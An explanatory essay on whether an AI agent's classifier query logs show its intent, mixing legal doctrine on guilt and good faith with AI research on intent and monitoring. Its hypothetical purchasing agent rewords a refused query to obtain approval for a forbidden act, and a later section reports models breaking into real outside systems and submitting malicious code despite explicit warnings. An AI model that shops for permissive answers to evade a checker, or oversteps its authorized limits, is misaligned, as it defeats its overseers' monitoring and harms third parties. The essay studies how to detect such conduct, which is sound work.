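# Classifier Query Logs as Evidence of an AI Agent's Intent and as a Monitoring Signal

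## What is a conduct classifier, and what does its query log record?

A conduct classifier is a model that takes a description of a planned act from an AI agent and determines whether a given set of rules permits it. The rules might be a statute, a trade association's code or a company's purchasing policy. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as placing orders or sending emails instead of only writing text for a person to read. A consultation is one question about one planned act, together with its answer. The classifier's operator can store every consultation in a query log, which records which agent sent the question, when it was sent, the act described and the answer returned.

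Such a log is interesting because the agent asks its questions before it acts. If an agent asks whether it may do something, gets a no and does it anyway, its operator (the person or firm that deploys the agent and answers for it) can hardly call the act a misunderstanding. If an agent rewords a question until it gets a yes, a monitor might detect the pattern in the log. But operators may have their agents stop asking if every question is logged, and the questions themselves can reveal business plans. The value of the evidence depends heavily on the type of classifier and on exactly what the log records.

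### Classification institutions

The idea of a shared source of answers about conduct is older than AI agents. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked how a group with no police and no court with enforcement power could keep its members from cheating. Their model has two buyers and one seller. Each buyer pays a price *P* for a good that costs the seller *c* to deliver properly, and the seller occasionally gets a chance to skimp and save *c*. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

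The seller gives next period's profit a weight of δ relative to this period's, where δ is between 0 and 1. A boycott by one buyer deters the seller from skimping only if *c*, the amount skimping saves, is below δ*P*/(1+δ), where *P* is the price. A boycott by both buyers deters the seller if *c* is below 2δ*P*/(1+2δ). With a price of 100 and δ at 0.9, those limits are about 47 and 64, so if skimping saves the seller 55, a boycott works only if both buyers join.

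The buyers therefore need each other, but each has a private sense of what counts as cheating that the other cannot reproduce. A late delivery, for example, might ruin one buyer and not bother the other. Hadfield and Weingast propose a third party that classifies the seller's conduct as wrongful or not wrongful, using reasoning that everyone can follow. The third party doesn't punish anyone, but gives the people who do a common answer to act on. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include English common law and the customs of a village as its elders state them. Hadfield's later work calls this kind of third party a classification institution.

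The model requires only that the group's members pursue their own interests, so they need not be human. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents built on language models. It put one such agent into a simulated fruit-harvesting game, among players with pre-programmed behavior and one or more institutions that approved or disapproved of ways of harvesting. An agent with an added module for reasoning about institutions identified the institution the group actually followed faster than an agent without the module, and was better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. This is a toy setting, and it tested whether an agent can find the right authority, not what the agent does when the authority's answer is inconvenient.

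Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose a public version in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They start from the premise that no operator can write instructions for every situation, and that the law also has gaps. People deal with the gaps by asking a lawyer or a colleague, or by watching what the courts do, but agents would need something that works at their speed.

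Hadfield and colleagues propose Model Specification Institutions, such as citizen assemblies, expert panels or digital juries, whose members are chosen through democratic procedures rather than by an AI developer. Each institution would write and maintain a document defining acceptable conduct, then use it to produce worked examples and reward models, which score behavior for use in training. It would also provide, or help others provide, an interface that an agent can query when making a decision. For hard cases, the interface could refer the question to a human jury or return a prediction of what such a jury would decide. Real jury decisions would regularly be used to check and correct these predictions.

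This is a proposal, and nobody appears to run a public classifier of this kind, let alone one with a log that anyone has studied. Only one of the routes in the proposal leaves a query log. An agent that trained on the examples, or that reads the document and reasons from it, could follow the rules perfectly without ever querying the classifier.

### Advisory consultations and gates

Hadfield and colleagues describe an advisory interface, which the agent may choose to query and whose answer does not itself stop the act. A gate, by contrast, is a classifier that every act must pass. One example is the permission classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

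Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured another gate, the decision point of a product called Oathpost. Each time an agent tries to use a tool, for example to send an email or query a database, the request first goes to the decision point, which checks it against rules the organization has written. The decision point records its decision before returning "allow", "deny" or "a human must approve". It is a rule engine, not a language model, but it also sits between the agent and the act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a gate in the same position that would apply contracts and legislation. It could allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to another system for decision.

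The same entry means different things in the two kinds of log. In a gate's log, an entry shows that the agent tried to do something, and a denial is close to a failed attempt. The entry isn't evidence of doubt or care, since the agent would have produced it in any case. In an advisory log, an entry shows that the agent chose to ask before committing itself, which it might have done out of conscience or to learn what the classifier would flag. If an act took place and the gate has no record of it, either the agent got around the gate or the gate failed. If an advisory log has no record of the act, the agent most likely didn't ask, as agents usually wouldn't.

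In practice, the line between queries an agent is required to make and those it chooses to make will presumably be blurred. A retailer might instruct its agent to consult an advisory classifier before dropping any supplier. The agent's first query about a supplier then shows only that it followed the instruction, but a second query about the same supplier may be its own idea. The log doesn't record the instruction, so anyone reading it would have to learn about the instruction from another source.

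A gate's settings can cause a similar problem. The Oathpost decision point has an "observe" mode, which records a denial when a call breaks the rules but lets the call run. If an investigator finds a series of denials, each followed by the forbidden act, the agent may have been defiant, or the operator may have been testing new rules before enforcing them. Shaw's records include both the decision and the "effective" decision because a log with only the first would be misleading.

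### The purchasing agent's two questions

Hadfield and colleagues motivate their proposal with the example of an agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer has told the agent to choose by price, quality and reputation for things like on-time delivery, and there are far too many suppliers for a person to check each choice. In one scenario, the agent sees a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to stop buying from a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a retailers' trade association could set up a Model Specification Institution whose document commits members to resisting this sort of political pressure.

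Suppose the association has done so, and suppose the supplier's offense was to criticize the official. The agent asks the association's classifier whether it may drop the supplier on that ground. The answer is no. Seven minutes later the agent asks about the same supplier again, and this time the reason it gives is late deliveries. A plausible log, with one further column for where each piece of information comes from, would look like this:

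| Field | First consultation | Second consultation | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and operator | Purchasing agent, for the retailer | The same | The agent, or a credential it presents |
| Time | 10:02 | 10:09 | The classifier |
| Planned act | Stop buying from the supplier | The same | The agent |
| Described facts | The supplier criticized a local official | The supplier delivered late twice this spring | The agent |
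| Rule version | 3 | 3 | The classifier |
| Answer | Not permitted | Permitted | The classifier |
| Whether the act followed | No | Orders stop the next day | The retailer's purchasing system |

The entries are invented, but people who design records for agents already ask for most of the fields. Oathpost's records include each call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique number that links the record to the request. Blycha and colleagues want the agent's identity, the version of the clause applied, the verdict and the time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the request that started the agent and the scope of its permissions, but says the record should stay "minimal enough for privacy". As for the first row, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents should tell online platforms what they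 are there to do and on whose behalf. Their proposal concerns access to websites. The same declaration would work here, but it would be only as reliable as the check used to verify it.

The rule version matters when interpreting a second question. If the association had published version 4 at 10:05, a second question at 10:09 would be ordinary diligence.

The last column matters because different parts of a query log come from different sources. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that anyone who wants to check a claim about an agent must first name the records that would settle it and who writes them, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The classifier's staff can vouch for the time, the rule version and the answer, but the described facts are the agent's account, which the classifier took as given. The "permitted" at 10:09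 therefore establishes that the rules allow a retailer to drop a supplier for late delivery, but not that this supplier was ever late.

The log could also hold the description in a form that is hard to use. In the design of Blycha and colleagues, the record normally holds only a cryptographic digest of what the agent sent, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If someone later produces the text, the fingerprint proves that it is the original. But changing one word of a description gives an unrelated fingerprint, so nobody could tell from digests alone that the 10:09 question resembled the 10:02 one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database log that notes a call but omits the query and the data returned. Such a log "covers" the action but doesn't let anyone reconstruct it.

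The classifier cannot fill in the bottom row. Even a gate has difficulty doing so, as Shaw found in 70 test runs that deliberately crashed, froze or cut off parts of the decision point. Out of 155,946 requests, 287 got no answer but still left a record, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. Shaw concludes that the record lists decisions, not executions, so an auditor cannot assume that a recorded action ran. An advisory classifier is further removed from the action than a gate is, so an investigator needs the retailer's purchase orders to learn whether it dropped the supplier.

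In those 70 runs, every decision that a client received had exactly one record, but separate tests produced missing and duplicate records. Oathpost protects its records with a hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. A chain that has lost its newest records still passes the check, because the remaining links are intact. When Shaw deliberately weakened the database settings, five crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still verified. In other tests, with a slow server, 65 calls left two records each, one from the client after it timed out and one from the server, which continued with the call. All these tests ran on one laptop under induced faults, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in service. They do show that a repeated entry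 in a log can come from a system fault rather than a repeated query.

European law will soon require some record-keeping of this general kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. It applies from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 to the products in Annex I. As Zhao and colleagues point out, though, the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim, so a firm could presumably comply and still be unable to fill in the table above.

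### What the log leaves out

The largest omission is the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning traces along with its actions, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An investigator could use such traces to check whether the agent still considered the official's message in its planning after 10:02. But the agent's developer or the retailer would hold these traces, and the association's classifier receives only a question.

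The classifier also receives only the facts the agent chose to include. The second consultation does not mention the official, perhaps because the official was no longer involved, or because the agent had just learned that mentioning the official leads to a no. Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem in a constructed case, where a firm's agent sends an email after a user clicks to confirm it. Even complete records would not show what the user understood or intended. That case concerns a person's intent rather than an agent's, but the gap in the evidence is of the same kind.

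There are two explanations for the purchasing agent's behavior that morning, and both predict the same two log entries, seven minutes apart. In the first, the agent was learning the rule. It had two reasons for dropping the supplier. When it found out that the first was illegitimate, it set that reason aside and checked whether the second, a kind of reason the retailer had told it to consider, was enough. A conscientious human buyer might do the same. In the second explanation, the agent had already decided to please the official, and at 10:09 it was looking for a pretext.

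Hadfield and colleagues distinguish normative competence from normative compliance. Competence is the ability to predict what a community will punish and to act accordingly, which includes the skill of querying a classification institution when in doubt. Compliance is keeping to the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They stress that an agent can be competent without being compliant. The rule-learner and the pretext-seeker are both competent, which is why the second question is so well chosen, but they differ in compliance. The log omits most of the facts that bear on compliance, such as whether the agent knew about the late deliveries before 10:02 and whether it kept buying from other suppliers who were late just as often.

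## When do courts treat a person's questions as evidence of guilt?

Courts have long had to decide whether a person asked about a rule to learn what it required or to find a pretext for breaking it. Judges and jurors cannot observe what a defendant was thinking, so they infer it from what the defendant did, including what he asked and when. The rules and cases below all concern people and companies, so they apply to an AI agent's questions only by analogy, and some fit better than others.

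### From conduct to a guilty mind

Consciousness of guilt is the inference that someone who hid, lied or fled knew they had done something wrong. Massachusetts judges have a model jury instruction for it, *Consciousness of Guilt* (2024), whose main examples are flight, false statements, a false name, tampering with evidence and intimidating or bribing a witness. The notes add rarer examples, of which the closest to asking questions is an "inordinate interest in the details of a crime". Jurors must decide whether the conduct indicates feelings of guilt, and then whether those feelings tend to show guilt of the offense on trial.

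Federal judges have divided the reasoning from flight to guilt into four steps. In *United States v. Murphy* (1993), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required evidence that the defendant's conduct was flight, that he fled because he felt guilty, that his guilt related to the crime charged, and that he felt guilty about that crime because he had committed it. According to vLex's text of *U.S. v. Jackson*, a 1978 Seventh Circuit decision, the value of the evidence depends on how confidently one can draw each inference. Jackson had fled three and a half months after the crime, without knowing that anyone was looking for him in connection with it.

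Doubts about each step compound, so a juror who was 80 percent sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, would be only about 41 percent sure of all four.

A question can replace flight in this chain. For the purchasing agent's 10:09 question, an investigator would have to infer that the question was an attempt at evasion, that the agent made the attempt because it had registered the act as wrong, that the wrong was dropping a supplier to please an official, and that the agent actually did this. The second step is the hardest to apply to an AI agent. Massachusetts jurors look for "feelings of guilt", and nobody has established what would count as such a feeling in one. An investigator could at most show that the agent had received the first answer and that the answer changed what it did next.

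Judges warn jurors that the inference is weak even for people. Under the Massachusetts instruction, judges tell jurors that an innocent person might have many reasons for acting this way, that innocent people sometimes feel guilty, and that jurors may never convict on such evidence alone. The defendant also has a right to explain the conduct. The New York State courts' *4.24. Consciousness of Guilt*, a guide to the state's evidence rules, quotes a 1992 decision in which the judges observed that innocent people "may flee or lie to extricate themselves from situations that look damning". A committee of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, goes further in *3.18 Flight/Concealment of Identity* (2018) and generally advises judges against giving jurors any special instruction on flight.

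Two of the New York rules would help anyone reading a query log. The first is that a suspect's request for a lawyer during police questioning is not grounds for inferring guilt. The second is that jurors may treat an explanation as a guilty lie only if the prosecution has evidence that it is false, independent of the evidence of guilt. Without this rule, jurors could disbelieve the explanation because they thought the defendant guilty, then think him guilty because he had lied. An investigator who suspects that late deliveries were a pretext should therefore start with the retailer's delivery records. If the supplier was late twice, the agent's claim about the deliveries was true, though lateness might still not have been its reason.

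### When knowing the law is part of the offense

For most crimes it doesn't matter whether the defendant knew the law, so a question about the law is only indirect evidence. But some statutes punish only willful violations, so prosecutors have to prove what the defendant knew. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a criminal tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court defined willfulness as the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". The Court held that a violation isn't willful if the defendant sincerely misunderstood the law, even unreasonably.

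According to MyAttorneyUSA's 2024 copy of *Cheek v. US*, Cheek went to meetings where lawyers called the federal income tax invalid, studied the subject himself, and produced an attorney's letter stating that the Constitution did not authorize a tax on wages. He had a defense if this research had left him sincerely mistaken about what the tax code required, but not if he had understood the code and concluded that it was unconstitutional, because that conclusion revealed "full knowledge of the provisions at issue". Similarly, if an agent wrote to a classifier to argue that a rule was misguided, the entry would presumably be good evidence that the agent knew the rule applied.

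Another willfulness case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), involved a man who learned how a detection system worked and avoided triggering it. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case brief of the same name, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. An employee told him that casinos and banks had to report cash dealings above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. Prosecutors charged him with structuring, or splitting up a transaction to avoid a report.

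Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid one. The majority held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, because structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring* calls the Court "sharply divided". Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring later that year, but the distinction between wanting to avoid a report and knowing that structuring is illegal is still useful. If Ratzlaf had asked a conduct classifier whether he could split the payment to avoid a report, and the answer had been no, prosecutors would have had proof that he knew structuring was illegal.

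A query log would be strongest as evidence when it shows a "not permitted" answer followed by the act, because it then documents knowledge that prosecutors otherwise have to infer. In the purchasing agent's case, however, the trade association's code is not a statute, so breaking it breaches a legal duty only if a law or contract makes it one. The answer also went to the agent, so a court would still have to decide whether the retailer knew what its agent knew. A retailer that told its agents never to ask, in order to avoid this problem, might be accused of willful blindness instead.

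### Fei Yan's searches

In 2017 the SEC (2017), the US securities regulator, charged a research scientist named Fei Yan with insider trading. It opened its announcement with something he had allegedly typed into a search engine: "how sec detect unusual trade". Yan's wife worked at a law firm that was advising on a takeover of Stillwater Mining, and the takeover was not yet public. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which brought criminal charges the same day, gave a detailed timeline in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney And FBI Assistant Director Announce Insider Trading Charges*:

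| Date in 2016 | Trades in Stillwater options | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| November 22 | Buys 71 | |
| November 23 | Buys 200 | |
| December 1 | Buys 100 | |
| December 2 | | "process of acquisition" |
| December 6 | Buys 341 in the morning | Later that day, "how sec detect unusual trade" |
| December 7 | | "insider trading with international account" |
| December 8 | Buys 54 | |
| December 9 | Sells after the takeover becomes public, for a profit of about $109,420 | "insider trading cases" |

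Yan bought 712 of his 766 options before his first search about detection. For those purchases, the searches are evidence of consciousness of guilt in the ordinary sense, later conduct from which one infers earlier knowledge. They bear directly on his state of mind at the time of trading only for the last 54 options. The SEC (2018) was careful about this when it announced the final judgment, writing that he had searched for tips before "one of" his illegal trades. An investigator using a query log would likewise need to compare the times of the queries with the times of the acts.

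Yan had also searched for "stillwater merger" in early or mid-November, weeks before the public knew of any merger. That search suggests he already had the inside information, whether or not he thought using it was wrong. Massachusetts courts call this incriminating knowledge and distinguish it from consciousness of guilt. A consultation could supply the same kind of evidence, because an agent describes facts it had, or at least claimed to have, when it asked.

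SEC staff identified Yan from his trades, not his searches, after noticing profitable trading ahead of two acquisitions that the same law firm had advised on. He had also traded through an account in his mother's name, which he opened on June 4, 2016, according to *DOJ And SEC File Parallel Criminal And Civil*, a summary of the two complaints by the law firm A&O Shearman. That was six months before he asked about detection. Without the trades and the account, the searches would not have distinguished him from a journalist or a compliance officer. Yan pleaded guilty and received a 15-month sentence, so no jury decided how much the searches proved.

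### Chatbot records in court

People now put such questions to chatbots. Waldvogel and De Vynck reviewed public records and local news for the Washington Post and found 12 court cases in the past two years that cited chatbot logs (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, 2026). They caution that police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect, so the count is a poor measure of how often investigators use such logs. The cases newspapers report are probably also the more damning ones.

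Some of these logs contained outright threats rather than questions, and another included a teenager's request for help understanding something his father had said. Two of the cases depended on questions about detection. In Missouri, police suspected a student of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. In Michigan, a tire salesman whose former employer was suing him asked whether Yahoo could retrieve an email he had deleted, and then whether it could do so under a court-ordered subpoena. The judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information and made him pay some of the employer's legal fees.

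Most people who ask whether a deleted email can be recovered have just lost an email. The salesman's question counted against him because he asked it after the lawsuit had begun and mentioned a subpoena.

Such records are also revealing because people don't expect anyone to read them. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert quoted by ABC17 News, said that suspects believe their chats will stay confidential and so ask "very direct questions". They are often wrong, since a federal judge has already refused to treat one defendant's chats as privileged. An operator whose agents consult a classifier would know about the log from the start, so its agents' questions would probably be more guarded than the salesman's, and the log would reveal somewhat less than the human cases suggest.

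### Krafton's takeover plan

In the Delaware contract case *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the judge, Vice Chancellor Will (2026), used an executive's chatbot exchanges as evidence of motive. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if later sales were high enough. The contract left three of the studio's leaders in control of its operations, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. In May 2025 Krafton forecast, in its base case, that the studio's next game would trigger an extra payment of about $192 million.

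A colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that firing the three for cause would probably not cancel the payment. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force to negotiate a deal or take over the studio, and he asked what to do if negotiations failed. ChatGPT recommended, among other steps, locking down the studio's publishing rights and preparing materials for a legal defense. Will found that Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. Krafton then fired all three, giving as its only reason that they planned to release the game too early.

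In court, Krafton dropped that ground and argued instead that the studio's two founders had concealed their withdrawal from their old jobs, and that all three leaders had downloaded confidential data. Will rejected both grounds as pretexts and concluded that Krafton's real aim was to avoid the payment. She relied on the ChatGPT plan as well as internal messages, the forecasts and the witnesses' shifting testimony. This was a civil case, so facts only had to be proved more likely than not.

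Kim's conduct resembles the purchasing agent's under the second explanation, in which the agent gets an unwelcome answer and looks for another justification for what it wants to do anyway. Will's opinion also includes a way to test such a justification. Under a doctrine called mend-the-hold, a company that knew of a ground for firing someone but didn't use it at the time generally cannot raise it in litigation. If the company discovers the ground only afterwards, it must prove that it would have fired the person on that ground alone.

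Neither rule would apply directly to the purchasing agent, because it gave its second reason before it acted. An investigator could still ask whether the agent would have dropped the supplier for two late deliveries alone, and look at how it treated other late suppliers to try to find out.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the exchange about canceling the payment. He had passed ChatGPT's answer on to a colleague over Slack, which is how Will knew what it was. An asker could not delete a log held by a classifier's operator, so investigators would not have to rely on the asker having shared the answer elsewhere.

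The same opinion shows that people with innocent motives can act in ways that look guilty. As relations with Krafton broke down, one of the studio's leaders downloaded 99,902 files to personal devices and another downloaded 72,140. The third, asked about a large export of his own, told the studio's operations manager that he was "just backing a few things up". The judge called the downloads wrong and the third leader's answer incomplete. But she found that the three had reasonably feared losing access and wanted to protect the studio's work, and that they kept the files confidential and returned them. Someone who had seen only the download records and that answer would probably have suspected theft.

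### When asking shows good faith

Defendants also use their own questions to show innocence. The Ninth Circuit's *4.11 Advice of Counsel* treats a lawyer's advice as "a circumstance indicating good faith", which jurors may weigh when they decide on intent, rather than as a separate defense. The defendant must have told the lawyer all the material facts, received advice about the specific course of conduct before acting, and relied on it in good faith.

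To use the formal advice-of-counsel defense, a defendant must have asked a lawyer whether the conduct was legal and been told that it was, according to the law firm Bradley's *The defense of involvement — as opposed to advice — of counsel* (2024). A lawyer's presence is not enough. Bradley cites the cases against Sam Bankman-Fried and Donald Trump, in which the judges denied most of what the defendants wanted but left some room for evidence of a lawyer's involvement. By the same logic, an operator could not claim much credit for having a classifier available if its agent never queried the classifier about the act in question.

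Defendants who say they relied on a lawyer's advice often fail to show that they gave the lawyer all the material facts. In *United States v. Schlecht*, published by FindLaw, the Eleventh Circuit held that a precious-metals broker was not entitled to a jury instruction on advice of counsel because he had not proved that he made this disclosure. Other defendants fail to show good faith. *Advice of Counsel*, by the law firm Butler, explains that an insurer that "shops" among several attorneys for a predetermined opinion has not sought advice in good faith. Butler is writing about civil suits against insurers, but an agent does something similar when it sends a classifier near-variants, rewording its description of much the same act to get the answer it wants instead of switching advisers.

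If the official's message was still influencing the purchasing agent at 10:09, the "permitted" answer would help the retailer little, because it was based on a description that left out a material fact. Schlecht could not use his lawyer's advice for the same reason. If the message was no longer influencing the agent, the omission was arguably harmless. A court could examine the whole record before deciding which facts were material, but the classifier had to answer from the facts it received.

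Whether a court would accept a classifier as an adviser is an open question. The Ninth Circuit allows a similar jury instruction for good-faith reliance on an accountant, so the adviser need not be a lawyer, but an accountant is still a professional who is accountable for the advice. In a willfulness case, a retailer might not need the court to accept the classifier as an adviser. Because *Cheek* makes sincere belief the issue, the retailer could offer the logged answers as evidence of what it believed the rules allowed. Jurors would then have to decide whether it did believe this, and gaps in the descriptions given to the classifier would count against it.

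### Permission or detection

The most visible difference between these two groups of cases is the wording of the question. A person who asks "is this allowed?" may be willing to stop, while someone who intends to comply has less use for the answer to "how is this detected?" But wording can mislead in both directions. Kim first asked whether Krafton could cancel the payment, which is close to a permission question, and a programmer building a fraud monitor has a legitimate reason to ask how fraud is detected. Wording would also be less informative in a query log than in a search history. A conduct classifier outputs only whether an act is permitted, so an agent trying to learn what gets flagged would have to phrase its questions as requests for permission.

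A person's conduct after getting an answer is usually better evidence than the question itself. If they are told no and stop, that is good evidence that they respect the rule. Massachusetts judges often admit comparable conduct, such as cooperating with the police, as "consciousness of innocence", but they leave it to the lawyers to argue the inference and don't instruct the jury on it. A person who goes ahead after being told no can no longer use ignorance of the rule as an excuse.

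The purchasing agent did neither. After getting a no from the classifier, it changed its query and asked again. A client who changes the plan after a lawyer says no is using legal advice as intended, but one who changes only the description of the plan is shopping for a favorable opinion. The agent's planned act was the same in both queries, which looks like opinion shopping, but an agent trying to learn the rule would have left the same log entry.

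## How much does a pattern of questions prove about an AI agent's intent?

An investigator who says that the purchasing agent was shopping for an opinion has to know what it would mean for a program to act in order to please an official. Much of the research on this question leaves aside whether the program experiences anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for agents, uses "want" in a "purely behaviorist sense", for systems whose complex behavior tends to bring about particular outcomes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in describing systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals.

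### Definitions of intent for software

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a definition of intention that needs only a description of the agent's beliefs and preferences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. The test is whether an alternative act would score at least as well by the agent's own preferences if it too produced the outcome.

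Suppose the purchasing agent gives 5 points to pleasing the official, 2 points to more punctual deliveries and minus 3 to the trouble of switching suppliers. Dropping the supplier scores 4 and keeping it scores 0, so the agent drops it. If the official were going to be pleased anyway, keeping the supplier would score 5, and the agent would keep it. By this test, the agent intended to please the official. If deliveries were going to become punctual anyway, keeping the supplier would score only 2, and the agent would still drop it, so punctuality was a welcome side effect.

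Suppose both reasons are worth 5 points. Dropping the supplier scores 7. Keeping it scores 5 if one of the outcomes is guaranteed and 10 if both are, so the agent would keep it only if both were guaranteed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases by testing sets of outcomes and counting every member of a set with nothing superfluous in it as intended, so this agent intended both. Yet it would also have dropped the supplier for late deliveries alone, since 5 minus 3 is more than 0. It would therefore pass the test from the Krafton case, because the legitimate ground would have been enough by itself, while also intending what the trade association's code forbids. The association would have to decide whether it cares about what the agent intended or about whether the legitimate ground was enough.

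The answer also depends on which alternatives one considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, comparing the dropped supplier with another supplier who was late just as often rules out punctuality as the reason for dropping it and leaves the official as the possible reason.

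Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that part of this account can wrongly imply that an agent intends a lucky outcome it can't bring about, such as a viewer falling asleep with a video app still running. Their definition keeps the counterfactual test but counts only outcomes that the agent believes its decision can cause. Observers who don't know the agent's preferences can use another version of the test, in which they guarantee the outcome in advance and see whether the agent's behavior changes. In one example, a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

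The same test gave a misleading result on a translation task. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was, or may have made harmlessness outweigh helpfulness. An edit meant to guarantee one outcome can change other things too. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test matches the agent's actual reasons only if the agent always does what best satisfies its own preferences and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it's unclear how far this is true of language models.

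*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it had other options, could observe the result, could foresee causing it, and aimed at it. If nobody can establish the aim directly, Ashton infers it when the agent passed over actions that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. His definitions also cover oblique intent, the law's term for side effects that someone knew were practically certain, like the deaths of passengers when a man blows up a plane to collect the insurance.

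These definitions suit rules against causing a result, but the association's code forbids acting for a certain reason. An agent that dropped the supplier only because of late deliveries, knowing that the official would be delighted, would meet Ashton's definitions of both inferred aim and oblique intent, even though the code allows that decision. The counterfactual definitions fit this kind of rule better.

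In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring whole systems from 0 to 4 on each of five traits (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence) and averaging the scores. Nobody has validated the scale. It measures how far a system functions like an intentional actor in general, so a high score wouldn't explain why the system dropped a particular supplier.

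### Running the test on real agents

Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Investigators can't simply read an AI agent's intent either, but they can put the agent back in the same situation, change one fact and see what happens, which no court can do with a person.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its researchers edited the evidence in the records and reran the models from chosen points. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but edits that made the environment look more real did not meaningfully change its conduct, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often once the record contained clues that nobody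 had authorized the attack. Anthropic had earlier explained the incidents by saying that Claude believed its targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did the same with a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working summary, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When it was questioned separately with the same information, it usually answered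 that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they had answered that attacking would cause harm.

A consultation is probably more like those separate questions than like the task itself. If so, a carefully worded question to a classifier is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it returns to the task.

The retailer could restart the purchasing agent's model from 10:00 with an added message saying that the official had lost interest in the supplier. If the agent now usually kept the supplier, the official was the reason it hadn't before. The retailer would need many reruns, because a model's choices vary between runs. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) sensibly proposes generating counterfactual scenarios until the evidence is sufficient, and drawing no conclusion if it never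 is.

The association couldn't run this test from its query log because it doesn't have the agent or the agent's other inputs. The test may also get harder to run. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulations too often for them to trust the results.

### Seven explanations for a repeated question

Someone who has only the log has to consider other explanations for the near-variant questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action: over-eagerness, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. Repeated questions have at least three more possible explanations, because diligent agents, software testers and operators all have reasons to ask again.

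| Explanation | Why the agent asks again | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Diligence | It has learned the rule and is checking whether another reason or plan is acceptable | It looks up new facts between questions, and stops if the answer is still no |
| Software testing | Engineers want to see how the classifier handles small changes | A test account, regular timing, no purchases afterwards |
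| Confusion | It misread the request or the answer | The wording drifts, and the damaging fact comes back in later versions |
| Over-eagerness | It treats the refusal as one more obstacle to finishing the job | It pushes past other obstacles in the same way |
| Injected instructions | An attacker's text, in an email or web page, has redirected it | The text appears in its inputs shortly before the first question |
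| Operator's orders | The retailer told it to find a wording that passes | The retailer's instructions, or the same pattern in all of its agents |
| Evasion | It wants approval for an act it still means to carry out for the forbidden reason | The damaging fact disappears from the question but still drives the act |

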